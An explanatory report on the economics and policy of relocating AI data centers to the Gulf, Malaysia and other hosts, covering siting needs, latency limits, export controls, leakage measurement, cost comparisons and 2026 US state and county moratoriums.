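# Relocation of AI data centers to the Gulf, Malaysia and other low-cost hosts

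## What does it mean for AI computing to relocate?

Artificial intelligence runs in data centers, and a few countries hold most of them. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States accounts for about 45% of the electricity that data centers use worldwide, China for 25% and Europe for 15%. Developers in the United States and Europe now wait years for grid connections and face local opposition, while the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and others offer land, power and capital. Relocation means that companies unable to build in the established centers may build in these newer ones instead. The stakes are highest for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of developing them. A central question in *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*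 (2026), a scoping paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, is whether constraints at home will push a meaningful share of frontier AI infrastructure overseas.

"Relocation" of AI computing usually means that the chips, money and customers meant for one site end up at another. The word is a little misleading, because companies rarely take down a working data center and ship it.

### What a data center contains, and what it needs from a site

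An AI data center is a set of buildings full of computers for training and running AI models. The chips that do this work, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), sit in cabinets called racks, which are a little over two meters tall. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI. A rack in an ordinary data center draws about 10 kilowatts. Fans cannot remove that much heat from an AI rack, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. Chillers outside the building then release the heat into the air.

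Before the AI boom, a data center might have been a single city building of 100,000 to 300,000 square feet. Fortune (2026) describes the new ones as millions of square feet on hundreds or thousands of acres of remote land. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, occupies 875 acres. Epoch AI estimates that the campus costs $32 billion, including equipment, and needs about as much power as Seattle.

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Epoch AI uses the word only for a site's AI-specialized chips, excluding the ordinary servers beside them. Analysts measure compute in chips, operations or megawatts (MW), with 1,000 MW to the gigawatt (GW). Megawatts are useful for comparing sites but easy to misread, because a site draws more power than its chips do. Epoch AI distinguishes four levels, each including the one before: the GPUs, the servers around them, all the IT equipment,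 and the whole facility with its cooling, lighting and electrical losses. If cooling and losses add 30% to what the equipment draws, a campus with a 1 GW connection runs about 770 MW of equipment. Two developers who both announce "a gigawatt" may therefore mean quite different amounts of compute.

AI computing includes both training and inference. Training produces a model, and inference runs the finished model for users or for agents (programs that use a model to work through a task on their own). Training and inference need different things from a site.

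AI training can take place far from users because nobody is waiting for a reply during a training run. Uptime Institute's *Choosing an AI training venue* (2026), a note from a data-center advisory firm, therefore treats the latency of outside networks (the delay they add) as irrelevant and remote sites as suitable. Within a cluster, however, the chips exchange data constantly, so designers pack them close together, and a large training run is simplest where one site can supply all the power. This need for power rules out more places than distance from users does. Epoch AI estimates that American AI data centers will need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. The upper figure is about 5% of average US power generation but around 90% of Britain's, so Britain could power a few very large sites but not the whole American buildout.

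Distance matters somewhat for inference because a person or a program is waiting for the result. Signals in fiber travel at about 200,000 km per second, so they cover the 2,500 km from Texas to New York in about 12.5 milliseconds. A model that writes 100 words a second needs about 10 seconds for a 1,000-word answer, roughly 800 times as long. Epoch AI concludes that the user's location matters surprisingly little for running language models, with exceptions such as autonomous vehicles and AI-driven video games.

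Qu and colleagues include the exceptions in a model of where the world could put its data centers. They assume that 5% of computing, such as robot control and real-time machine vision, must stay local, while a quarter of the work on AI servers can go anywhere. The rest can move if a request and its reply take no more than 100 milliseconds, a limit they adopt from International Telecommunication Union recommendations. They allow 0.010 milliseconds per kilometer for the round trip, add 20% because cables do not run straight, and set aside 5 milliseconds for processing. The maximum distance is therefore (100 − 5) ÷ (0.010 × 1.2), or about 7,900 km. Abu Dhabi is roughly 5,500 km from London and 11,000 km from New York, so under this rule a Gulf site can serve Europe but not the American east coast. A request from New York would exceed the limit by about 40 milliseconds, which a user who already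 waits ten seconds for an answer would not notice.

Under these assumptions, more than 95% of the capacity that grid delays would otherwise hold up could come online in 2030 in the model, with Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula as the preferred locations. The shares of work that can move are assumed, and the model's constraints are energy, water, fiber, land and financing. The result therefore describes what is possible on the networks rather than forecasting what companies will do.

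Companies' location choices so far look less flexible. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* describes inference as driving construction in and near big cities. The newsletter currentclimatedp, in *The IEA Weighs in*, reports two findings by the International Energy Agency (IEA) that are in some tension: AI's energy use has already shifted from training to inference, and data centers still cluster around population centers and fiber networks. The clustering suggests that inference is harder to move in practice than in theory, and that training is easier to send abroad. It does not show that inference has to be in those places, because the pattern includes data centers of every kind, and some customers want their data kept in their own country whatever the delay.

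### Four places for one cluster

The host is the country where a data center stands, whoever owns or uses it. A cluster's host, its owner's home country, its user's home country and the country whose law controls its chips can all differ. For a cluster on the large new campus in Abu Dhabi, the host is the UAE, the owner may be an Emirati company, and the user may be an American AI developer with customers in India. The chips are subject to US export rules.

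Such mixtures are common. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data center projects outside the United States, with data up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, which the study uses as a proxy for compute. The true share could well be higher, because the researchers could not identify the operator for 36% of the value. More than one government can therefore claim authority over the same data center. The host government can do so because the building is on its territory, and the operator's home government because it has authority over its own companies. The government of the people whose data is inside may also have a claim. Whether a claim gives a government actual control depends, as Richardson and colleagues point out, on enforcement power, the company's cooperation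 and existing agreements between the governments.

The number of countries that host AI computing depends on how hosting is defined. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that a census of cloud providers by Oxford researchers found AI chips in cloud data centers in 33 countries, 24 with hardware suited to training and nine with hardware only for inference. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had such data centers both on their own soil and controlled by their own cloud companies.

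US export controls on advanced AI chips depend on who the buyer is as well as where the chips are going. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, requires a license to export these chips to certain countries. It also requires one for a buyer, "wherever located", whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). China is one of the embargoed countries, so a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a license for chips in Malaysia just as it would in Shanghai. After BIS stopped enforcing a broader rule in 2025, exporters began to doubt that this requirement still applied. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did, according to the law firm note *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To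 D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, 2026).

Relocating AI computing changes the country that hosts it. The move can add a second government with power over the site without changing the owner, the user or the reach of US export law.

### What happens to a blocked project

When a permit refusal, a lawsuit, a grid queue or a moratorium (a temporary legal halt on approving or connecting new data centers) stops a project, the developer can cancel it, wait, move it within the country or move it abroad. One outcome can turn into another. The Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, a planned 22-million-square-foot complex that its backers once promoted as the largest such development in the world, counted as delayed for two and a half years before it was cancelled. The county approved the rezonings in December 2023. A state appeals court later voided them in a case about public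 notice, and in July 2026 the developer QTS terminated the project and dropped its appeal, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia's future* (2026).

Cancelling a project also doesn't necessarily cancel the compute planned for it. Huff (2026) reports in *Texas data center project pulled after facing community backlash* that Diode Ventures withdrew a data center from rural Henderson County, Texas, in the same month and blamed Governor Greg Abbott's tougher line on such developments. The withdrawal doesn't show whether the eventual tenant found room in the next county, in another country or nowhere. Some blocked projects may never have represented much compute, since a developer can pursue several sites for a single campus and expect to lose most of them.

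Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition had blocked or delayed in three months. That total combines projects that open late with projects that never open, so it can't establish how much computing has relocated. Delay does give developers a reason to look elsewhere. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that one lost year costs an illustrative 100 MW American data center more than $500 million over its life.

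### The leakage rate

The relocation of computing can be measured the way climate economists measure carbon leakage. If some countries make emitting carbon dioxide expensive, some factories may move to countries that do not. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them. For computing, the leakage rate is the compute built abroad because of a restriction, divided by the compute the restriction removed at home.

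Suppose a restriction in one region of a country blocks 10 GW of data centers. Developers build 5 GW elsewhere in the country and 2 GW abroad, and never build the other 3 GW. The country ends up with 5 GW less than it would have had, and the world with 3 GW less. Leakage is the 2 GW built abroad divided by the country's 5 GW loss, or 40%.

| Seen from | Compute lost | Rebuilt outside because of the restriction | Share replaced |
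|---|---|---|---|
| The region | 10 GW | 7 GW | 70% |
| The country | 5 GW | 2 GW | 40% |
| The world | 3 GW | none | none |

Dividing the 2 GW by the 10 GW to get 20% would mix a regional loss with a national one. The 40% doesn't carry over to a national ban either, because a national ban would also close off the rest of the country. The 5 GW that moved to other regions would then have to go abroad, be delayed or be cancelled, and the regional case doesn't show how much would fall into each group.

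The leakage rate also depends on when it is measured and in what unit. If the missing 3 GW opens three years late, the world has 3 GW less capacity in the first year but no shortfall in the fourth. A gigawatt abroad may also run older chips than the gigawatt it replaced, or use more of its power for cooling. Leakage would then be lower when measured in computing operations than in megawatts.

For carbon, several models of the Kyoto Protocol in the IPCC survey estimated leakage at between 5% and 17%, while one with different assumptions about heavy industry gave a range of 25% to 130%. A rate above 100% means that the policy raises the world total. For compute, this would happen if a developer that lost 5 GW at home found a cheaper foreign site and built 6 GW there. However, the carbon figures are a poor guide to the size of compute leakage. The IPCC expects low rates partly because transport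 costs favor local production, but a data center's output costs almost nothing to transport. On the other hand, a data center abroad may need a US license for its chips, while a cement maker needs none for its kilns, and the limited supply of advanced chips can also change how much compute leaks.

Models made in advance tend to show more carbon leakage than studies made afterwards, according to *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse*, a brief from the environmental economics institute Resources for the Future. Estimates of how much compute could move should be discounted for the same reason.

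### Relocated, or merely new?

The word "because" makes the definition hard to apply. A new campus in the Gulf or Malaysia counts toward leakage only if it would be smaller, or absent, without the obstacle at home. It may instead be additional, built by a company that is already building all it can in the United States. It may serve local demand from banks, ministries and users in the region, or the company may have planned it before the obstacle arose. Resources for the Future makes the same point about factories, whose investment can shift for reasons unrelated to the policy, such as growing demand elsewhere.

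The easiest cases to rule out are campuses whose land deal and power contract came before a moratorium, since the moratorium cannot have caused them. If the developer enlarged the campus afterwards, the enlargement could still count as relocation.

The company's own capacity plan would be better evidence. If its worldwide target for 2028 stayed at 10 GW while the American part fell from 9 GW to 7 GW and the foreign part rose from 1 GW to 3 GW, then 2 GW moved. If both parts rose, the foreign campus looks more like an addition, though some of it could still be relocation, because the American part might have risen faster without the restriction. Companies seldom publish such plans, but equipment is easier to trace. Chips or transformers ordered for a blocked site and later delivered abroad would be strong evidence of a move.

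Who uses a campus should indicate whether it was built for local demand. A campus that mostly answers requests from its own region, or serves customers who must keep their data in the country, was unlikely to have been built in Virginia, but one that trains models for a developer in California could have been built almost anywhere with the power. However, Epoch AI notes that outsiders often do not know for sure who uses the compute in a finished data center. Developers' public statements deserve less weight than any of this evidence, since a company in a permit dispute gains by threatening to leave.

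Without inside information, researchers can estimate relocation only by comparing hosts. Suppose a host was adding 500 MW a year before a moratorium in another country and 900 MW a year after it, while similar hosts with no connection to the moratorium went from 500 MW to 800 MW over the same years. The general boom probably accounts for 300 MW of the first host's 400 MW increase, which leaves an estimated 100 MW a year of relocation. The estimate is weak if the hosts are not truly similar, and good matches are hard to find because few countries can offer a gigawatt quickly and US export rules treat them differently.

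## How much money and time does a foreign site save?

A developer that loses a site at home will go abroad only if a foreign site is profitable. The cheap electricity that hosts tend to advertise lowers the total cost only slightly, because electricity is a small part of what an AI data center costs. Most of the rest is spent on equipment, which has much the same price everywhere.

### The yearly cost of a gigawatt

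In Epoch AI's model, a typical American site with 1 GW of IT equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year. The model assumes that a large cloud company owns the site and fills it with Nvidia's GB200 servers. Most of the cost is capital, which the model converts to a yearly figure using a capital recovery factor, the share of the purchase price that the owner must earn back each year to replace the asset and pay for the money tied up in it. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer.

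For purchase prices, Epoch AI's database of the largest sites gives typical figures of $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else, per gigawatt of server power. Combining the two sources gives a rough breakdown:

| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $30 billion × 0.24 | $7.2 billion |
| Buildings, cooling, electrical equipment | $14 billion × 0.13 | $1.8 billion |
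| Electricity | 7.1 billion kWh × 8.34 cents | $0.6 billion |
| Total | | $9.6 billion |

The total is about $1 billion higher than Epoch AI's, probably because a gigawatt of servers includes more chips than a gigawatt of all IT equipment. The proportions are more reliable. About three-quarters of the money goes on chips and servers, and 6 or 7% on electricity. The electricity row assumes that the equipment runs at 71% of its capacity and that cooling and losses add 14% to its power use.

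The brokerage Bernstein calls labor costs negligible, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Even a thousand employees at $150,000 each would add $150 million, less than 2% of the total.

The first two rows of the table include financing costs. If servers last five or six years and buildings last fifteen, financing makes up $2 billion to $3 billion of the $9 billion capital cost. A similar estimate comes from the accounts of CoreWeave, an American company that borrows heavily to buy Nvidia chips and rents them out. It paid $640 million in net interest in the second quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), while its active power grew from about 1 GW to 1.5 GW, according to The Energy Mag. That is about $2 billion a year per gigawatt, although some of the debt was for sites not yet running. In the third quarter, net interest rose to $846 million, or 23%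 of revenue, based on figures in EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026).

How long the chips last affects the yearly cost far more than where the data center is located. In Epoch AI's model, that cost is about $13 billion if IT equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. The $6 billion difference is ten times the entire electricity bill. The next generation of hardware won't change the proportions much. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports a Foxconn estimate of up to $47 billion to build the site and $1.3 billion a year for power.

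### What cheap electricity is worth

A data center drawing a constant 1 GW uses 8.76 billion kWh a year, so each cent cut from the price per kWh saves about $88 million a year. A real 1 GW site draws somewhat less than its maximum, so its savings would be slightly smaller.

Power in parts of the United States is already cheap. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) puts grid power at 5.5 cents per kWh in Houston and below 6 cents in East Texas and Georgia, against 18.5 cents in southeastern California. Even free electricity in Abu Dhabi, Saudi Arabia or Johor would therefore save a Houston developer only about $480 million a year, under 6% of the yearly cost. Compared with the 8.34 cents that Epoch AI uses as an American average, free power would save about $730 million. A more plausible saving of two cents per kWh is worth $175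 million a year, or 2% of the yearly cost.

A European developer could save more by moving than an American one. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), puts British industrial electricity prices at about three times American ones. Its American figure of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour implies about 22 cents in Britain. Moving a data center that draws a constant gigawatt from Britain to Houston would save more than $1.4 billion a year, which is enough to influence where a company builds. But a Gulf host would then have to compete with Texas as well as Britain.

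ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* finds that American data centers are much more cost-efficient than Chinese ones, because their better semiconductors more than make up for China's cheaper electricity.

### What a month is worth

A host can also offer a shorter time to power, which is the wait between choosing a site and receiving enough electricity to run it. Estimates of how much a site earns per month of operation vary by a factor of three.

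Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100 MW site earns nearly $200 million a month at first, or about $2 billion per gigawatt. They assume that a GB200 rents for $10 an hour and is used 70% of the time. Newkirk and colleagues value an hour on an H100, an older Nvidia chip, at $2.40. Their 100,000-chip facility has a design load of 131 MW, so its chips would earn about $1.3 billion a month per gigawatt if they ran constantly. CoreWeave's actual revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $2.58 billion on an average of perhaps 1.25 GW, or $0.7 billion a month per gigawatt. The CoreWeave figure is the safest because it includes long contracts and older chips.

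Even at CoreWeave's rate, one month of revenue equals the savings from eight years of power at a cent less per kWh. But this comparison overstates the value of speed, because a late site still earns most of its revenue, only later, and its owner also pays for the chips later. A fair comparison has to discount both the delayed revenue and the delayed chip costs.

The Carnegie model calculates costs over a twelve-year life, with a real cost of capital of about 6%. For its 100 MW American site, a year's delay costs $543 million, three months' delay costs $178 million, and doubling the electricity price costs $441 million. Most costs scale with size, so a gigawatt site would lose roughly ten times as much. Doubling the price adds about 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, so each extra cent costs a gigawatt site about $0.6 billion over its life. Each month of delay costs it between $0.45 billion and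 $0.6 billion. Opening a month sooner is therefore worth about as much as cutting the power price by a cent or slightly less for the site's whole life.

Suppose a foreign host offers power for three cents less per kilowatt-hour than Texas, but the site takes six months longer to open. The cheaper power saves $1.8 billion over the life of the site and the delay costs $3.5 billion, so the developer should stay in Texas. If the Texas grid connection is then delayed by a year, the foreign site becomes the better choice by a wide margin.

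### Which hosts are faster?

Published times measure different things, and several describe only the queue for the grid.

| Place | Reported time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia | up to 7 years | grid connection for a data center |
| Texas | 2 to 3 years | grid connection, mainly for new power plants |
| Malaysia | under 3 years | grid connection for a data center |
| UAE | 22 months | project approval to first operation |
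| United States, favorable states | 24 months | project approval to first operation |
| United Kingdom | 34 months | project approval to first operation |
| Germany | 42 months | project approval to first operation |

All of these figures come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who took most of the queue times from the International Energy Agency. Neither their model nor their list of queue times covers Saudi Arabia or Ireland.

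The UAE's two-month lead is too small to support a firm conclusion. It is based largely on a forecast for one unfinished campus, Stargate UAE, and does not account for delays from the war with Iran. It also depends on a cautious upward adjustment to the American figure. In the sample of twenty American projects, sites with their own power took an average of 13 months and grid-connected sites took 25. The researchers raised these to 18 and 30 months because queues are growing and the sample may favor fast projects, then averaged the two to get 24. Without that adjustment, the American average would be 19 months, three months shorter than the UAE's.

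In the study's model, a data center in the UAE is worth 3.5% more over its life than one in the United States, or about $3.5 billion per gigawatt. Based on the study's delay figures, the two months saved by building there account for only about a third of that advantage. Taxes and other costs presumably account for the rest.

The 22 and 24 months also start after the developer has its permits and a power source. Local opposition mostly comes before that point, so the comparison understates what a developer gains by leaving a county that opposes its project. A host government that can direct a state-owned utility to connect AI sites first, as the UAE's can, offers developers certainty as well as speed.

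American developers can also bypass the grid by generating their own power. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW site online in 122 days. Newkirk and colleagues compare four options across the continental United States: the grid, off-grid gas, and two designs of off-grid solar with batteries. The grid generally has the lowest energy cost. Once the researchers also count the computing lost while a site waits for power, the better solar design, which takes two years to build, becomes the cheapest option in 85% of locations. That share falls to about 55% if gas plants take three years instead of four.

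This speed is expensive. In West Texas the solar design delivers power at 27 cents per kWh, so a constant gigawatt would cost about $1.9 billion a year more than at Houston's grid price. The extra cost makes sense only where the wait for the grid is long. In the model, the grid is still the better choice in East Texas and Georgia, where a connection takes three years. On-site power is also harder to supply to the largest campuses. Gas works well for hundreds of megawatts, but the turbine maker GE Vernova is sold out through 2028, and solar needs about four acres for each megawatt of panels. The case for going abroad is therefore stronger for a gigawatt campus than for a 100 MW site.

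### When delay costs little

A delay is most expensive when the chips have already arrived. A developer with $44 billion tied up in a finished site loses $220 million a month at a 6% cost of capital. If the chips last five years, they also lose about $500 million in value each month.

If the buildings are finished but the developer hasn't bought the chips, only $14 billion is idle, at a cost of $70 million a month. Before construction starts, the developer may hold little more than land, which is about 1% of the capital cost and costs roughly $2 million a month to hold. Developers usually take delivery of chips at the end of construction, so a long permit fight ties up very little money.

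The developer may still lose the profit it would have made, depending on whether it could have used the chips elsewhere. Newkirk and colleagues charge each project the full rental price of its chips for every year before it opens, reasoning that the chips could be earning money at another site. A company that orders its chips late, or sends them to another site that already has power, doesn't bear that cost. This assumption affects the choice of power source. At a rental price of $1.61 an hour instead of $2.40, off-grid solar loses its advantage over the grid in half of the locations.

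When chips are scarce, blocking a project may cost its developer a lot of money without reducing the world's supply of compute, because another site runs the chips. A fast foreign host is worth much more when chips are plentiful and sites with power are scarce, because a delay then reduces the supply of compute until another site opens.

Two trends are making delay more expensive. Chip rents were rising in the summer of 2026. Fortune reported that CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said the company's newest chips were "setting new highs". Companies are also signing longer contracts with chip designers, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that fixed delivery dates could leave chips in warehouses without power to run them.

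### What can cancel the saving

In the slow-growth scenario of Qu and colleagues' global siting model, moving abroad cuts construction costs by 46%, from $17.70 to $9.60 per watt. These figures exclude chips and servers, and adding $30 billion of hardware per gigawatt reduces the saving to about 17%. The comparison is also with an expensive alternative, sites that generate their own power in congested regions. Canada, not the Gulf, receives 47% of the relocated capacity in that scenario.

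A hot climate adds a modest cost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that cooling a 100 MW site costs $60 million more over its life in a hot climate than in Finland, equivalent to about one cent per kWh. Water can cost more, because a site with its own power plant needs water for generation as well as cooling. Qu and colleagues find that water constraints in West Asia add as much as $1.50 per watt to the cost of such a site, or $1.5 billion per gigawatt. New fiber links add at most about $0.18 per watt.

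Backup power for a training site doesn't have to be expensive. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that raising uptime from 90% to 99% is worth about 20 cents per kWh, but that going beyond 99.9% isn't worth the cost at any location they studied. Inference for paying customers may need higher uptime.

Insurance and risk can cancel the whole saving on power. An annual premium of 0.5% on a $44 billion site is $220 million, equivalent to 2.5 cents per kWh, and a premium of 1% is equivalent to five cents. Phillips-Robins and colleagues use these two rates, along with construction delays and higher shipping costs, to model a short and a prolonged war in the Gulf. In their model, a UAE site is worth 1.7% less than an American one in the short war and 7.8% less in the prolonged war. If investors want one percentage point more return in a risky country, that adds another $440 million a year, also equivalent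 to five cents per kWh.

American tariffs and taxes can make a foreign site more attractive. If buyers bore 60% of a 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, the tariff would cost a one-gigawatt American site about $1.7 billion over its life. Losing typical state tax breaks would cost about $3.4 billion, as much as a rise of nearly six cents per kilowatt-hour in the power price. Repealing those tax breaks would therefore give developers a stronger financial reason to leave a state than an ordinary increase in electricity rates would.

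### Cheap capital

Gulf governments offer capital as well as energy, and the capital can save a site more money. If a state fund finances a $44 billion site and accepts a return two percentage points lower than private investors would, the site saves $880 million a year. That is nearly twice what a site in Houston would save if its electricity were free.

Cheap capital matters most to developers that depend on debt. CoreWeave made a net loss of $709 million on revenue of $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a lower interest rate would help it a lot. A large cloud company that pays for construction out of its own profits gains less. Cheap capital is also separate from the advantages of the site, because a state fund can invest in Texas as easily as at home. It draws computing abroad only when the fund requires developers to build in its own country.

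Subsidies work in much the same way but have to be large. India has much lower building and labor costs than the United States but ranks below it because construction is slower. India has announced a tax holiday for foreign companies that use its data centers, and in an optimistic case this could lift it above the United States, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues' ranking.

### How companies choose

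There is less evidence on how companies actually choose their sites than modeling of how they should. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) maps AI data centers worldwide and estimates which factors matter to each company. Older data centers are spread out near their users, while the new AI sites form large clusters, for reasons that vary by region and company. This pattern is consistent with companies looking for large blocks of power, but it doesn't show whether they choose sites to get power quickly or at a low price.

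People in the industry put speed first. One Wall Street analyst told the Carnegie researchers that "power rules everything right now", whatever it costs. Ostrovsky argues that operators who can pay for chips can probably pay for power. There are exceptions, such as the French AI company Mistral, which is investing €1.2 billion in a cluster in Sweden. The European think tank interface attributes that choice to relatively cheap and mostly low-carbon electricity. European power prices are high enough for that to make sense.

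Lower costs are a weak explanation for why an American developer would relocate. About 2% more revenue at an American site would erase the UAE's 3.5% cost advantage in the Carnegie model. The model assumes that revenue is the same everywhere, but the researchers' own check of cloud prices found most countries within a 10% band and South Korea 23% higher. A developer with a powered site in Texas has little financial reason to leave. The reason to move is strong for a developer facing a seven-year wait for power in Virginia, though Texas may be as attractive as Abu Dhabi.

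## Are the US and Europe turning data centers away?

American counties now often reject data centers, and two states paused approvals in 2026. But no national government in the United States or Europe has banned them outright, and a developer who loses one site can usually look for another in the same country. Europe's biggest hubs have less room than America's because their grids are full.

### The state pauses

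The main American restrictions of 2026 stood as follows on December 5.

| Place | What stops | Size covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | new state environmental permits | 50 MW and above | in force since July 14, no fixed end |
| Texas | grid approvals, until an audit ends | 75 MW and above | in force since August 3, audit due in December |
| Texas | environmental permit reviews | data centers | reviews under way again by November 18 |
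| Loudoun County, Virginia | new applications | data centers | board voted for a pause in September |
| Hill County, Texas | new data centers | data centers | county withdrew it after a lawsuit |
| Virginia, statewide | new data centers | data centers | proposals only |

New York's moratorium is the first to cover a whole state. It ends when a state agency finishes a study of how data centers affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Governor Kathy Hochul expects that to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to the law firm Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The order exempts local permits, state applications that were already complete, and sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, according to MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*.

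By May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW of data centers to New York's grid, according to Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State*. The pause could delay at most that much capacity, and probably less, since a place in the queue is only a request. The rules may still get stricter. French (2026) reported in *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium* that the legislature passed its own package in June, including a one-year halt on permits. A bill with stringent regulations was on its way to the governor in early December, according to Dalban (2026) in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*.

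Texas matters more because a developer blocked in New York or Virginia would probably go there. Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's utility commission and its grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data center seeking a connection before approving any more. Foley's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) puts new requests for power at 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centers. The data center share, about 427 GW, is not far below the combined average output of all US power plants. Most of those requests cannot be real projects, and the audit is partly meant to identify the ones that are.

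The pause looks short. ERCOT is vetting the first 300 of the 1,800 projects waiting for a connection, and none of those 300 can move forward until mid-December, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. The connection study results were still due by April 9, 2027 when the law firm Gibson Dunn wrote *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT*. Another law firm, Pillsbury, notes that the utility commission let ERCOT keep processing projects during the audit. Many projects fall outside the directive, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026).

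Texas is also asking developers about water, public subsidies, ownership and effects on local communities. Patel (2026) reported in *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* that several companies, including Skybox Datacenters and the bitcoin miner Mara, had committed to the governor's standards within a week. They risked fairly little by doing so. Regulators conceded to a Texas House committee in August that they have no explicit authority over the community questions and would rely on voluntary statements, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

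A senior member of that committee also plans a bill to repeal the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, and expects it to pass. The repeal could hurt developers more than the audit. By the Carnegie Endowment's figures, losing typical state tax breaks costs a one-gigawatt site about as much as opening six or seven months late.

### Counties and the shrinking list of willing states

*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Most of these were temporary halts while officials wrote development standards. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centers, voted in September to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

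Not every county can block data centers. Hill County, Texas, withdrew its moratorium after developers sued, according to FOX 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*. The top official of Angelina County, also in Texas, told residents that state law gave the county no authority to stop development.

Statewide bans have had little success so far. S&P Global reports that by July 2026, lawmakers in 14 states besides New York had considered bills to ban or delay data center construction. Six of the bills failed and a governor vetoed another. Legislators kept trying, and Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers* (2026) reported new proposals in October. Sundberg's *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* (2026) reports that Washington State Governor Bob Ferguson backed tighter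 regulation in December, while environmental justice groups pressed for a construction moratorium.

States that still allow data centers are competing less hard for them. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that 11% of bills in the 2026 sessions would have created or increased incentives for data centers, down from 32% in an older set of bills. Many of the 2026 incentive bills rewarded developers for reducing harm. Bernard tracks legislation for an environmental justice group, but counting incentive bills leaves little room for bias.

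The timing of restrictions may matter as much as their number for relocation within the United States. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that governments increasingly adopt them before any developer has proposed a project. A county that pauses data center development early is ruled out as an alternative site before any developer needs one. Heatmap's *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) lists Arizona and Ohio, both large data center markets, among the states that could pause development next.

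### Queues, tariffs and transformers

Local opposition is only one cause of data center delays. The research firm Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50% of the data centers planned for 2026 to open late or never, and blamed power constraints and shortages of grid equipment as well as opposition (Hiar, *Data center construction delays grow*, 2026). About a quarter of the projects due in 2025 were also delayed, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world’s data centers may be delayed* (2026).

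Utilities have begun to charge data centers for power they reserve but do not use. In July 2025 Ohio regulators approved a tariff for the utility AEP Ohio that requires new data centers above 25 MW to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years. AEP Ohio's list of requests then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Virginia approved a similar rule for its largest utility, Dominion, starting in 2027.

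Much of the 17 GW in the Ohio figures was probably never going to be built, so it shouldn't all be counted as lost compute. Unlike developers with a tenant and financing, those merely holding several places in line cannot sign a 12-year commitment. Tariffs like Ohio's may speed up real projects by clearing the queue ahead of them.

Developers also have to wait for electrical equipment. The data center contractor Introl, in *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, gives waits of 128 to 144 weeks for power transformers and 45 to 80 weeks for switchgear, which controls and protects electrical circuits. Introl sells services to the industry, so its figures need some caution. If they are roughly right, a developer who orders a transformer after getting a permit waits more than two years for it. Going abroad doesn't necessarily shorten the wait, because buyers in the Gulf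 and Malaysia buy from many of the same manufacturers. A foreign host is faster only if it has already bought the equipment or has a substation with spare capacity.

### Europe's full grids

Europe's limits on data centers are older than the American backlash and come mainly from grid operators and planners. Data centers used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024. In December 2025 the Irish energy regulator set terms under which new data centers can connect to the grid, after years in which the Dublin area had been almost closed to them. Each new data center must have generation or storage, on or near its site, that can meet its full demand. Within six years it must also cover 80% of its yearly consumption with new renewable power generated in Ireland.

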